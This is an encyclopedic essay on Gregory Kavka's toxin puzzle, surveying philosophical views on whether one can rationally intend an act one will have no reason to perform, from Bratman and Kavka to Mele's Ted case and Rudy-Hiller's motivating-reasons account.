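# The toxin puzzle: whether you can rationally intend an act you will have no reason to perform

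## The billionaire's offer and the argument that you cannot win the money

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about intention and rational choice that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin tomorrow afternoon. You do not have to drink it to get the money, which depends only on your intention and which you receive hours before you would drink.

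Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers widely agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to, even though the offer looks like free money. They disagree about why, and a minority think she could form it after all. A second question is whether she should drink the toxin that afternoon if she has somehow already got the money.

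### The offer

In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but would not threaten your life or have lasting effects. Your spouse, a biochemist, has confirmed this. At midnight a brain scanner reads whether you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. You have no doubt that the scanner is accurate, so bluffing is pointless. If it detects the intention, the million will be in your bank account by ten in the morning. After that you are free to change your mind, and nothing you do with the vial can affect the payment. Your daughter, a lawyer, has checked the documents.

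You cannot win the money by intending tonight to drink the toxin while planning to change your mind tomorrow, because to intend something is to be settled on doing it. This is different from wanting to do it or predicting that you will. You can intend to go to the dentist on Thursday while wanting to stay at home, and you can be sure that you will sleep badly tonight without intending to. Suppose that your plan at midnight is to collect the money and pour the toxin down the sink. You are then settled on pouring it away, and the scanner will detect that intention. As Kavka points out, at most you intend to intend to drink.

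Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests precommitting by arranging an outside incentive tonight, so that you will have a reason to drink tomorrow. You could sign a contract that gives everything you own, including the million, to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin, or you could hire a hitman to kill you unless you drink it. Either way, you would have a miserable day but end up rich. But the billionaire's contract rules out such incentives, along with hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or forgetting the main facts of the situation. Kavka concedes that promising yourself to drink might help if you were someone who takes pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, but he stipulates that you are not.

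Next you look for evidence that drinking goes with winning, as in Newcomb's problem. In that thought experiment, a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expected you to choose. Your choice is evidence about money that you can no longer affect. Similarly, if past winners of the billionaire's offer had all gone on to drink, and past losers had not, you might persuade yourself that you had to drink to win the million. But your nephew, a private investigator, finds that you are the first person to get the offer (or, in a variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers). Shortly before midnight you are gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin", but you cannot become settled on drinking it that way.

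### The payoffs

Kavka puts no price on the illness. Suppose that avoiding it is worth $10,000 to you. Then the four combinations of intention and act come out like this:

| | You intend at midnight to drink | You do not intend at midnight to drink |
|---|---:|---:|
| **You drink in the afternoon** | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| **You do not drink** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In each column, not drinking is worth $10,000 more than drinking, and in each row, intending to drink is worth $1,000,000 more than not intending to. If you could simply choose a cell, you would choose the one where you intend to drink but don't, which is worth the full $1,000,000.

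A person cannot choose the intention and the act independently. Someone who plans to get the $1,000,000 by intending to drink and then not drinking has already decided not to drink, so she lacks the intention and gets nothing. Fear of the illness does not stop her, since she would gladly take the outcome worth $990,000, illness included, over $0. If the billionaire had offered to pay for the drinking itself, there would be no puzzle, because she would drink, spend a day in bed and be rich. But the offer pays for the intention, so by the afternoon she either has the money or does not, and she has only to choose between being ill and being well.

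In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the optimal course of action, but concluded that the action it recommended was irrational and that the model was therefore useless to a rational player.

### Benefits of intending, and the linking principle

People do not usually form intentions for pay. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, argues that we settle on plans in advance because we have limited time and attention for reasoning, and because we can coordinate with each other only if we can predict what we ourselves will do. Once you have settled on the 8:15 train, for example, a friend can arrange to meet it. The point of an intention like this is mostly the act it leads to.

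Some intentions also bring an autonomous benefit, one that comes from having the intention whether or not you ever perform the act. Rudy-Hiller collects several examples from the literature. Suppose you keep going back and forth between two restaurants for Friday night. Deciding now lets you stop thinking about it and get on with your work, and you get that benefit even if the restaurant you chose closes on Thursday. Or suppose a neighbour will help you move house this week only if he sees that you intend to help him next month. The billionaire's million is a purely autonomous benefit, because it comes entirely from intending to drink the toxin.

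In the restaurant case, it seems reasonable to decide now for the sake of a quiet mind, because eating at either place on Friday will be sensible. Rudy-Hiller attributes the general rule to Bratman, who allows autonomous benefits to count in deliberation as long as you expect that carrying out the intention will be rational. Under this linking principle, it is rational to intend a later act only if you do not expect it to be irrational to perform that act when the time comes. If you hear on Monday that Thursday's concert is cancelled, for example, you cannot rationally go on intending to drive to the hall, however much the prospect of an evening out would cheer you up in the meantime.

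The principle concerns what you expect it to be rational to do, which can differ from what you expect to do. Joseph Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, words it in terms of what you expect to do, so that you may not suppose, while making a plan, that you will fail to carry it out. A smoker who intends to refuse the next cigarette but rather expects to give in violates Alberts's version, though he meets the first because he expects that refusing will be rational. The difference matters less for the toxin, since a rational person who expects drinking it to be irrational will normally also expect not to drink it.

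### The argument in steps

With these terms, the case for saying that you cannot win is short:

1. You get the million only if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.
2. It is rational to intend a later act only if you do not expect it to be irrational to perform that act when the time comes (the linking principle).
3. Tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so drinking it will be irrational.
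4. At midnight you know this.
5. So you cannot rationally form the intention, and without it you do not get the million.

Most of the detailed conditions in the story protect one of these steps. The scanner's accuracy protects step 1, because with a less accurate machine you might win by pretending well that you intend to drink. The ban on side bets protects step 3, because if you had bet your entire wealth that you would drink the toxin, it would be sensible to drink it.

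The ban on forgetting rules out two ways around the argument. If you could forget before midnight that the money comes without the drinking, step 4 would fail. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, shows that forgetting after midnight would also work. You could arrange tonight for the toxin to end up in your afternoon tea, and for you to forget about it by then. At midnight you could then intend to drink it tomorrow, by accident, along with the tea. You would know that you had no reason to drink toxin, but you would have a reason to drink tea, and you would not be going to act irrationally. In Mele's version, the billionaire also pays only if you are convinced at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, which makes step 4 an explicit term of the deal.

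Hypnosis, by contrast, could give you the intention without refuting any step of the argument, because step 5 denies only that you can form the intention rationally. The ban on hypnosis is needed in the story to keep you from winning the money that way, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Rudy-Hiller separates rational constraints on intentions, which limit what you can rationally intend, from metaphysical constraints, which limit what can count as an intention at all. The linking principle is a rational constraint, so the five steps leave open the possibility that someone could irrationally talk themselves into intending to drink the toxin, and so win the money. Kavka went further, holding that you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, because intentions rest on reasons for the intended act. That claim requires a theory of intention that the numbered argument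 does not supply.

### Where the case came from

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the problem before the toxin puzzle existed, in his 1956 paper *An Essay on Bargaining*. He considered threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out, such as a driver's threat to run into anyone who refuses to give way, or a union's threat to strike at great expense over a few cents an hour. Carrying out such a threat hurts both sides, and once the threat has failed there is nothing left to gain by it. In Schelling's words, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end." To make such a threat believable, he suggested staking your reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying the threat out. The billionaire's contract forbids arrangements of this sort.

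Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, moved from the threat to the conditional intention behind it, meaning an intention to do something if a certain condition is met. Someone who intends to take a taxi if the last bus has gone has that intention even on nights when the bus comes. Kavka's example is a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The only reason he doesn't kill him is that no insult comes. Kavka mainly asked whether a nation could rightly intend a nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. He also noted that intentions can have what he called autonomous effects, because other people respond to them. A small country may deter a larger one from invading by being disposed to resist any invasion, even if resistance would be suicidal.

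If a deterrent intention works, the occasion for acting on it never arises, and one might suspect that the paradoxes depend on this. The toxin puzzle, which grew out of a conversation between Kavka and the philosopher Tyler Burge about the 1978 paper, removes this feature by making the intention to drink unconditional. You will have the chance to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon whether or not you win the money. The puzzle also leaves morality out, since only you stand to suffer. This isolates the gap between having good reason to intend an act and having good reason to perform it.

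### Which step each view rejects

Step 1 follows from the terms of the offer, and step 4 is hard to deny if you accept step 3. So the dispute is mainly about steps 2 and 3.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reject step 3. Rudy-Hiller names them as the most prominent dissenters from the usual verdict. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2002), Gauthier says that the test for keeping a commitment is whether you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment. By that test, you compare $990,000 with $0 and ignore the $10,000 you could save by not drinking. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* considers another argument for the same conclusion, that an intention works like a promise to yourself and so gives you a reason to drink. Levy thinks both arguments fail.

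Defenders of rational irrationality accept that drinking would be irrational and reject step 2 instead. They hold that you can rationally make yourself disposed to act irrationally if the disposition benefits you. On updateless and functional decision theory, step 3 fails for a different reason. Older theories assess one act at a time, but these assess an agent's general policy or decision procedure, and drinking can be part of the best policy.

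| View | Step 2: the linking principle | Step 3: drinking will be irrational | Can a rational person win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasons for an act can support intending it (Kavka) | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| You cannot intend what you are convinced you will not even try to do (Mele) | Puts a condition on belief in its place | Accepts | Not in ordinary circumstances |
| Planning theory (Bratman) | Accepts | Accepts | No |
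| Acting on a rationally adopted plan is rational (Gauthier, McClennen) | Accepts | Rejects | Yes, and she should then drink |
| Having decided gives you a reason to drink | Accepts | Rejects | Yes, if that reason outweighs the illness |
| Rational irrationality | Rejects | Accepts | Yes, if the terms leave her a way to change herself |
| Updateless and functional decision theory | Accepts | Rejects, if the scan tracks what she will actually do | Yes, and she should then drink |

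## The view that only reasons for an act can support intending it

Kavka goes further than the linking principle. He thinks you can hardly form the intention even irrationally, and his explanation starts from what an intention is.

### Kavka's diagnosis

Kavka observes that you could easily win the prize if intentions were commands you gave yourself, or if they were decisions and decisions were acts of will fully under your control. You would only have to give the command or make the decision at midnight. He thinks intentions are better understood as dispositions to act that are based on reasons to act, meaning features of the act, or of its possible consequences, that you value. If you intend to go to the dentist on Thursday, your disposition to go is based on something you value about going, such as getting rid of a toothache. You value nothing about drinking the toxin or its consequences.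 In Kavka's view, you cannot intend an act that you have no reason to perform, "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". The qualification leaves open whether you could intend to do something pointless but harmless.

Kavka also argues that reasons for intending can diverge from reasons for acting. We judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and the two usually agree. But intending to drink the toxin would make you rich, while drinking it would be irrational. Kavka says that you must then either act irrationally, fail to form an intention that would benefit you, or convince yourself of the false belief that you must drink to win.

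Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. He holds that your reasons for action constrain what you can intend, just as your evidence constrains what you can believe.

### Money for a belief

The blog post *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005) gives the example of someone offering you a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. However much you want the money, you will look at the lawn and still believe it is green. Heuer (2018) gives a more ordinary example in *Reasons to Intend*, where believing that Trump is a good president would improve your chances of getting an attractive job. That may well be a reason to have the belief, but you can't simply form the belief for that reason. You would have to produce it indirectly, perhaps by reading only what his admirers write. Hiring a hypnotist to make you intend to drink the toxin would be similarly indirect.

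The comparison between belief and intention works well when the evidence, or the reasons for action, are all on one side, but less well when they are balanced. Suppose the prize is for believing that the number of blades of grass on the lawn is even. You have no evidence either way, and the money won't get you to believe it, because the natural response to balanced evidence is to have no opinion. When your reasons for action are balanced, however, you can simply pick an option. Mele points out that people facing two equally good options sometimes toss a coin, though the result is no evidence of which is better, and that picking an option this way is forming an intention.

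So reasons for action seem to constrain intentions less tightly than evidence constrains beliefs, and Heuer also finds the parallel between intention and belief problematic. The parallel supports what Kavka says about the toxin, where all the reasons are against drinking, but it does not establish that only the merits of an act can ever lead you to intend it.

### Object-given and state-given reasons

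The dispute over this wider claim uses two terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An object-given reason to intend an act comes from the merits of the act itself, as when the toothache gives you a reason to intend to see the dentist. A state-given reason comes from the benefits of intending the act. The million would be a state-given reason to intend to drink the toxin, if it is a reason to intend to drink it at all. *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend* (Morauta 2010) offers a simple test for a closely related distinction, which is whether the fact that gives you a reason to intend the act is also a reason to perform it. The million fails this test because it is not a reason to drink the toxin.

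Nobody in this debate denies that it would be good for you to have the intention. But sceptics about state-given reasons deny that this benefit is a reason to intend to drink the toxin in the same way that a toothache is a reason to intend to see the dentist.

A sceptic can say that the million gives you an excellent reason to try to make yourself intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to intend to drink it. According to Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, what people ordinarily call a reason for an attitude is sometimes only a reason to want that attitude or to set about acquiring it. The sceptic's view fits Kavka's remark that the schemer at most intends to intend. But it doesn't explain why you can't form the intention for the sake of the million. As Heuer notes, someone who mistakenly believed that such a benefit was a reason for the attitude still couldn't respond to it directly.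 The sceptic also needs an account of what forming an intention involves.

### Hieronymi and Shah

Pamela Hieronymi's account starts from the definition of a reason. Many philosophers define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), she argues that this definition fails to distinguish two sets of considerations, only one of which is the proper kind of reason for the attitude. She prefers to think of a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. Applied to the toxin, her argument runs roughly as follows:

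1. To form the intention to drink is to settle the question whether to drink.
2. A consideration is the right kind of reason for that intention only if it bears on that question.
3. The million bears on whether it would be good to have the intention, but not on whether to drink.
4. So the million is the wrong kind of reason for intending to drink.

This explains why concentrating harder on the money does not help. More thought about the million only confirms that the intention would be worth having, which you already accept, and gives you no reason to drink the toxin.

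Gertken and Kiesewetter explain in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* that the phrase "wrong kind of reason" comes from a debate about value. Some philosophers analyse a thing's value in terms of reasons for favourable attitudes towards it. But if a tyrant threatens to kill you unless you admire him, you have some sort of reason to admire him, even though the threat doesn't make him any more admirable.

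Nishi Shah reaches a similar conclusion in his 2008 paper *How Action Governs Intention*, which Heuer discusses in detail. Shah starts from the way we deliberate. When you ask yourself whether to intend to go to Leeds, you find yourself asking whether to go to Leeds. He calls this transparency, because you look straight through the question about your intention to the question about the act. With its steps spelled out, the argument is:

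1. To settle in deliberation whether to intend an act, you must settle whether to perform it.
2. Only reasons for or against performing the act bear on whether to perform it.
3. A consideration is a reason to intend the act only if it can help to settle, in deliberation, whether to intend it.
4. So only reasons to perform an act are reasons to intend it.

Shah argues that deliberation works this way because the concept of intention, as we use it in deliberation, carries a standard of correctness, which an intention meets only if the reasons for the act support it. He rejects the alternative explanation that intentions aim at what ought to be done, as beliefs are sometimes said to aim at truth. If this aim regulated intentions strictly, weak-willed people could not intend things they believe they ought not to do, as they in fact do. If it regulated them loosely, it could not explain why deliberation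 excludes the benefits of intending altogether.

Heuer objects that people can violate standards. If Shah is right about the standard, you *should not* form the intention to drink for the sake of the million, but he set out to explain why you *cannot*. She adds that there are sometimes reasons to violate a standard, and a million dollars seems to be a good one. She also doubts the first step of his argument. Suppose you ask whether to intend to have pleasure. By transparency, you should ask whether to do pleasant things, and the answer may be yes. But intending to have pleasure might still be a bad idea, because setting out to enjoy yourself can spoil the enjoyment.

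### Morauta's defence of state-given reasons

Morauta suspects that much of the unease about state-given reasons comes from an argument that people rarely state:

1. If a fact is a reason for you to intend an act, you could intend the act for that reason.
2. If a fact is not a reason for you to perform an act, you could not intend the act for that reason.
3. So if a fact is not a reason for you to perform an act, it is not a reason for you to intend it.

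He has some doubts about the first premise. Suppose Will loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for him next door. Intuitively, the party is a reason for him to go next door and to intend to go. But he could not do either for that reason, because if he knew about the party, it would not be a surprise.

Morauta's main target is the second premise, which he finds in Kavka, Hieronymi and Shah. As stated, the premise is false, because people can be mistaken about what counts as a reason. For example, Erica has a beer in front of her on a Tuesday and mistakenly believes that the fact that it is Tuesday is a reason to drink the beer. She can intend to drink it because it is Tuesday, even though that is no reason to drink it. A sceptic can repair the premise by restricting it to facts that the person believes are no reason to perform the act.

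Morauta challenges the repaired premise with a painless version of the toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, you intend to raise your arm in a minute's time. She can detect the intention very reliably, and she will transfer the money before the minute is up. You know that actually raising your arm will gain you nothing. Morauta is fairly sure that he could form the intention for the money, perhaps with a little psychological training, and quite sure that somebody could.

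This evidence comes from introspection, and a convinced sceptic may not share it. But Kavka could accept the example, because he limited his claim to acts you have substantial reasons not to perform, and you have no reason either to raise your arm or to keep it down. If Morauta is right, the example refutes the claim that every intention rests on a reason for the act, but not the weaker claim that Kavka applied to the toxin.

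Morauta relies more on everyday examples, which he thinks the literature has neglected. In one, which resembles the choice between two restaurants, Claire can't decide between a film and dinner with her friends, and deciding would let her get back to work. Settling on the film early would also let her buy a cheap ticket and tell her friends not to cook for her. Rudy-Hiller credits Randolph Clarke with a similar example, and Thomas Pink with one about stability. Pink thinks that if you expect to stick to one intention but would probably waver if you formed its rival, you could choose the first because it is firmer, to avoid a mismatch between what you intend now and what you do later. Morauta suggests that New Year's resolutions and the like may work this way too. You might resolve to have no more than two drinks at dinner partly because resolving will help you resist a third.

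### Reasons for not deciding yet

Mark Schroeder gives a different argument against the sceptics. He agrees that you cannot respond directly to the million in the toxin puzzle, but he denies that this is because the reason is state-given, since he thinks people can respond directly to some other state-given reasons. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, he argues that the usual theory, on which the right kind of reasons are just the object-given ones, cannot account for the right kind of reasons *against* intentions and beliefs.

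A reason to put off a decision is an example of what he has in mind. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Portugal and one in Norway, and the airlines will publish their fares tomorrow. That is a sensible reason not to settle on either country today, but it is not a reason against going to either, since either may turn out to be cheaper to reach. You can respond to it by waiting, without any trick. So it seems to be a reason of the right kind, and it concerns the state of having decided rather than the trip itself.

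*How Reasons Bear on Intentions* (2013) replies that Schroeder's central argument does not show that a right-kind reason can bear on an intention without bearing on its object. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's account of practical reasoning. A sceptic might also say that deciding is itself an act, so tomorrow's fares are an ordinary reason against doing it today. Schroeder has conceded some points to his critics but still holds that the theory is too restrictive.

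Shah and Schroeder agree that a reason to act is also a reason to intend to act. Heuer disputes this. You have a reason not to go into space without a spacesuit, but you aren't at fault if you have never formed an intention about it. You may have a reason to do something spontaneously, but an intention to be spontaneous would defeat itself. These examples do not refute Kavka's claim that intentions depend on reasons for action, because that claim doesn't imply that every reason for action calls for an intention. But they do make it harder to argue that the benefits of intending can't count as reasons to intend because reasons to intend are simply reasons to act.

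### Why the holiday is different from the toxin

Now suppose the fares have been published and are the same, and you would enjoy the beaches in Portugal exactly as much as the mountains in Norway. You have spent an hour every evening for two weeks comparing hotels, and deciding tonight would give you your evenings back. This is not a reason to go to Portugal, because you would get the evenings back whether or not you went. But you could sensibly decide on Portugal tonight, partly to be done with the question.

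A sceptic will divide the work between two reasons. The lost evenings are a reason to make up your mind, and the beaches are the reason to intend to go to Portugal. I find this division less helpful than it looks<br>

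## The view that intending requires believing you will act

Kavka thinks your reasons prevent you from winning, but other philosophers think your beliefs do. At midnight you expect that you won't drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, because the money will already be in the bank. If you cannot intend to do something that you expect not to do, this expectation is enough to prevent you from winning the million, whatever is true about reasons for intending.

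### Three theses about intention and belief

In *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), the philosopher Paul Grice imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When a friend says he will enjoy it, the man replies that he may not be there, because the police are coming to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by evening. The friend complains that the man should have said he intended to go *if* he was free. Grice concluded that you intend to do something only if you believe you will do it. On his analysis, you intend an act when you will it, in a sense close to wanting it wholeheartedly, and believe that your willing it will lead you to perform it.

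Gilbert Harman also held, in *Practical Reasoning* (1976), that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, defends the view that intending entails this belief, though the belief is not part of the intention. All three accept the entailment thesis that if you intend to act, you believe you will.

The identity thesis is the stronger claim that an intention is itself a special kind of belief. Clark attributes it to David Velleman and Kieran Setiya. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman defined an intention as an expectation that you will act, which makes itself true, which you have because you want it to come true, and which represents itself as having both features. For Setiya, an intention is a belief about what you are going to do that itself moves you to do it. Marušić and Schwenkler say in *Intending is Believing*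 that to intend to do something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that you will do it.

The exclusion thesis is weaker than either of these. It allows you to intend something without believing that you will do it, as long as you don't believe that you won't. Donald Davidson's carbon-copy case is the standard argument for requiring no more than this. Davidson at first denied that intentions were distinct mental states, but Ferrero's *Intention* describes how he reversed this position in 1978, when he turned to intentions for future action. In his paper of that year, *Intending*, a man presses hard on his pen because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. But if ten legible copies come out, he has made them intentionally. So he can intend to make ten copies without believing that he will.

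Defenders of the entailment thesis can reply that the man intends only to make as many copies as he can, and believes he is doing that. But if he needs exactly ten, and will start again if the tenth is illegible, it seems artificial to deny that he intends to make ten. A more cautious defender could say that whenever you do something intentionally, there is something you believe you are doing, such as pressing hard. This weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't require you to believe you will do the very thing you intend.

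In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go onto autopilot and ride straight past. The cyclist believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Bratman thinks it would normally be irrational for the cyclist to intend to stop while believing that he wouldn't, but he does not say that it would be impossible. Davidson held that you cannot intend what you believe to be impossible.

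Neither case shows that you can intend to drink the toxin. The copier and the cyclist both think they may well succeed, while you are confident that you will refuse. The copier also doubts whether his effort will work, whereas you know you could easily drink the toxin but expect not to try.

### What would remove the obstacle

All three theses prevent you from intending to drink if you expect to refuse, but they disagree about what would have to change.

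On the identity thesis, intending to drink would mean believing that you will drink, which contradicts what you already believe. Even if you could believe that you will drink, the belief would have to be of the right kind to count as an intention. Suppose a nurse will pour the toxin down your throat whatever you do. You believe that you will swallow it, but only as a prediction based on evidence about the nurse. The belief doesn't come from practical reasoning, and it doesn't help bring about the swallowing.

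On Grice's version of the entailment thesis, intending to drink the toxin requires both believing that you will drink it and willing to do so. Because you expect to refuse, you lack the belief. Even if you acquired it, you would still need to will the drinking, and the nurse's visit would not make you do that.

The exclusion thesis requires only that you stop expecting to refuse the toxin. Suppose you are so impulsive that your past behaviour gives you no idea whether you would drink it. The exclusion thesis would then no longer rule out your intending to drink, but the entailment and identity theses still would, because they require you to believe that you will drink. You would also still have to settle on drinking, and the exclusion thesis does not explain how you could do that for the sake of the money.

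Reasons still matter here, since you expect to refuse because you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. So for an ordinary person, Kavka's diagnosis and the exclusion thesis lead to the same conclusion. To tell them apart, we need a case in which someone has no reason to drink but doesn't expect to refuse.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The identity thesis has its own difficulty, because we normally want evidence for a belief before we adopt it. Before you choose Portugal over Norway, you have no evidence that you will go to Portugal. If deciding to go is coming to believe that you will, you seem to have formed a belief without evidence. Grice was already worried that such a belief would be a sort of licensed wishful thinking.

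Velleman answers that the belief makes itself true. Before you decide, you know that "I will go to Portugal" and "I will go to Norway" would each come true if you believed it. The evidence therefore leaves you free to believe either one. He calls this epistemic freedom.

This answer seems to open a way to the million. When someone offered you money to believe that grass is blue, the green lawn stood in your way. But you may adopt a belief without prior evidence if it would be true once you adopted it. So why not adopt the belief that you will drink the toxin, and let it make itself true? The million would then be a perfectly good motive for picking that belief over its rival. The argument runs:

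1. An intention to drink is a belief that you will drink, which makes itself true.
2. You may adopt a belief without prior evidence if you know that it would be true once you adopted it.
3. If you adopted the belief that you will drink, you would drink.
4. So you may adopt that belief, and by adopting it you would win the million.

The natural reply is to reject step 3. To defend it, Velleman has to explain what makes such beliefs come true in the ordinary case, and why this fails with the toxin. In his account, people want to know and understand what they are doing. Once you expect to go to Portugal, going there fits your understanding of yourself, and finding yourself on a plane to Norway would be baffling. The desire to understand what you are doing therefore gives you an extra motive to do what you expect, which is usually enough because you already had some motive for going to Portugal.

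In the toxin case, this extra motive alone has to outweigh a day of painful illness. Suppose you would pay $50 to avoid the discomfort of acting against your own expectation and, as before, $10,000 to avoid the illness. By the afternoon you would change your mind and refuse to drink. At midnight you know this, so you know that if you came to believe you would drink, your belief would be false. This is the same problem as in the grass example.

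This works, but it makes the verdict depend on how unpleasant the act is. Replace the toxin with a spoonful of cod liver oil, which you would pay $5 to avoid. Your motive for doing what you expect to do is now strong enough that the belief that you will swallow the oil would make itself true, and you could adopt it for the money. That may well be the right result, and it agrees with what Morauta thought about raising his arm for a million. But an unusually strong wish to act as expected would also let you win with the real toxin. You would then have a reason to drink, which is to avoid the discomfort of not acting as you expected, so your case would fall outside the puzzle and not solve it.

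Velleman could also appeal to desire, since he defines an intention as an expectation that you have because you want it to come true. You would like to expect that you will drink, since the expectation pays a million dollars, but you don't want to drink. So even if a hypnotist gave you the expectation, it would not count as an intention. But the definition rules out the million as a motive for intending without explaining why it must be ruled out. If your belief would reliably lead you to drink, and you had adopted it knowing that, you would seem as settled on drinking as anyone is on anything, and the scanner might reasonably detect an intention.

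The view does better if it appeals to your wish to understand what you are doing. Tomorrow afternoon, with the vial at your lips and the million in the bank, you might explain yourself by saying "I decided to drink this because the decision paid well". That explains why you made the decision, but not why you are still going through with it when you could put the vial down and lose nothing. Since you would find the drinking unintelligible, the wish to understand yourself also counts against it. But this explanation depends on whether you will have a motive to drink, so the idea of a self-fulfilling belief is no longer enough by itself.

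Marušić and Schwenkler can reject the argument more simply than Velleman, because they require the belief to rest on practical reasoning. If practical reasoning about whether to drink concerns the reasons for drinking, the million does not help. They can therefore resist step 2 without weighing your wish to act as expected against the pain of the illness, though their answer depends mostly on reasons for the act.

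### A man who can win

Mele set out to describe someone who has no reason to drink the toxin, knows this, and can still win the prize. His candidate is Ted. An evil genius is determined to make Ted drink every non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him. If Ted does not drink the toxin deliberately, he will drink it by mistake or while sleepwalking, and he cannot get rid of the vial. A person who prides himself on carrying out every intention would not meet Mele's conditions, because that commitment would give him a reason to drink.

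When the billionaire makes the offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and be paid for it. He decides to stir it into a milkshake in his kitchen at 12:01 the next afternoon. Mele gives Ted another peculiarity so that he won't drop the intention after collecting the money. Ted never loses an intention unless he intentionally abandons it, and he will have no reason to abandon this one, because he would then drink the toxin unintentionally, which he dislikes exactly as much as drinking it intentionally.

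Mele responds to the objection that Ted cannot intend what he thinks is inevitable. He replies that although Ted has no control over whether he drinks, Ted believes he can control whether he drinks intentionally. Ted is indifferent between drinking intentionally and drinking unintentionally, so the million can settle the choice, much as a coin toss can settle a choice between equally good options.

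Rudy-Hiller offers a more realistic example. Laura has Tourette syndrome and is stuck in a crowded room at a dull philosophy talk. She can tell that within a minute she will start cursing involuntarily, so she decides to curse now, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to stop the talk. She intends to do something she was going to do anyway, but unlike Ted, she has a reason to do it intentionally.

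Ted satisfies all three belief theses, or can be made to. He believes that he will drink and doesn't believe that he will refuse. On the identity thesis, his original prediction is not an intention, because it rests on his history with toxins. But the further belief that he will drink *intentionally* would be self-fulfilling if he adopted it, since nothing will give him cause to revise it. Ted's case therefore can't help us choose among the theses, but it does count against Kavka's claim that every intention rests on a reason for the act.

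More surprisingly, Mele concludes that when Ted drinks the milkshake the next day, he does so intentionally but for no reason. He doesn't drink it as a means to anything, because the money is already his, or for its own sake, because he doesn't like toxin. In Mele's view, Ted's intention isn't a reason either. If you ask me why I switched on my computer and I answer "because I intended to", I have told you that I didn't do it by accident, but I haven't given my reason.

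Davidson held that it is logically impossible to act intentionally without some appropriate reason. Philosophers already knew of cases that seemed not to fit, such as the small routine movements that make up a larger action. Mele therefore challenges a narrower thesis, that every intentional act the agent *intended* is done for a reason, and he thinks the case of Ted refutes that too. But he limits the exception to people who are convinced that they will do the thing whether or not they intend to. In his view, everyone else who acts as they intended still acts for a reason.

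Whether Ted's drinking is irrational depends on what it takes to have a reason. Suppose Sam wants a prize for swimming the English Channel but knows that he can't swim. On one conception, he has no reason to swim the Channel, since he has no reason even to try. By the same standard, Ted has no reason to avoid drinking, so his drinking is not irrational, though he has no reason to drink either. On another conception, Ted has a reason not to drink that he can't act on, and one could then call his drinking irrational. Rudy-Hiller thinks Ted's case casts doubt on the linking principle, but it does so only on the second conception. If Ted expects his drinking to be pointless but not irrational, he meets the principle's condition.

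Mele explains the difference between Ted and the rest of us by saying that you cannot intend to do something while you are convinced that you won't try to do it. This constraint is weaker than the exclusion thesis, since the copier could be quite sure that he will fail and still try. The two give the same result in the toxin puzzle.

Kavka pointed out to Mele that a less fanciful case like Ted's might arise in nuclear deterrence. A president might be convinced that a large nuclear attack would set off retaliation whatever he did, because the surviving generals would ignore an order to hold back. To deter an attack, he could form the intention to retaliate, just as Ted forms the intention to drink to get the money.

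### Rudy-Hiller's motivating reasons

Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted can win but thinks that Mele's constraint doesn't explain why you are convinced that you won't even try to drink. His answer uses the distinction between normative reasons, which justify an act, and motivating reasons, which explain what moved someone to do it. A murderer's motive, for example, can explain the murder without justifying it. Rudy-Hiller proposes a metaphysical constraint on intentions that we form by deliberating: you cannot intend to do something later if you believe that you will then have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally.

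Rudy-Hiller supports this with cases of people who see no justification for what they intend. A weak-willed man can intend to have another drink even though he thinks he shouldn't, and someone can even set out to do something because it is bad. But both can still tell what would move them to act. Intentions guide us through our capacity to check whether an act still makes sense, and Rudy-Hiller argues that this check concerns our motives rather than our justifications. His constraint doesn't require you to have an explanation ready, but it does rule out believing that there is none. In this respect it resembles the exclusion thesis and differs from Velleman's theory.

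According to Rudy-Hiller, Ted passes the test because he will have a motive for drinking. He will drink because he intends to and has no reason to revoke the intention. Rudy-Hiller agrees with Mele that this does not justify the drinking, but he thinks an intention can occasionally explain an act in the way a desire usually does. People sometimes do things out of wilfulness, merely because they have decided to. If the evil genius were the only explanation for his drinking, Ted could predict that he would drink but could not intend to.

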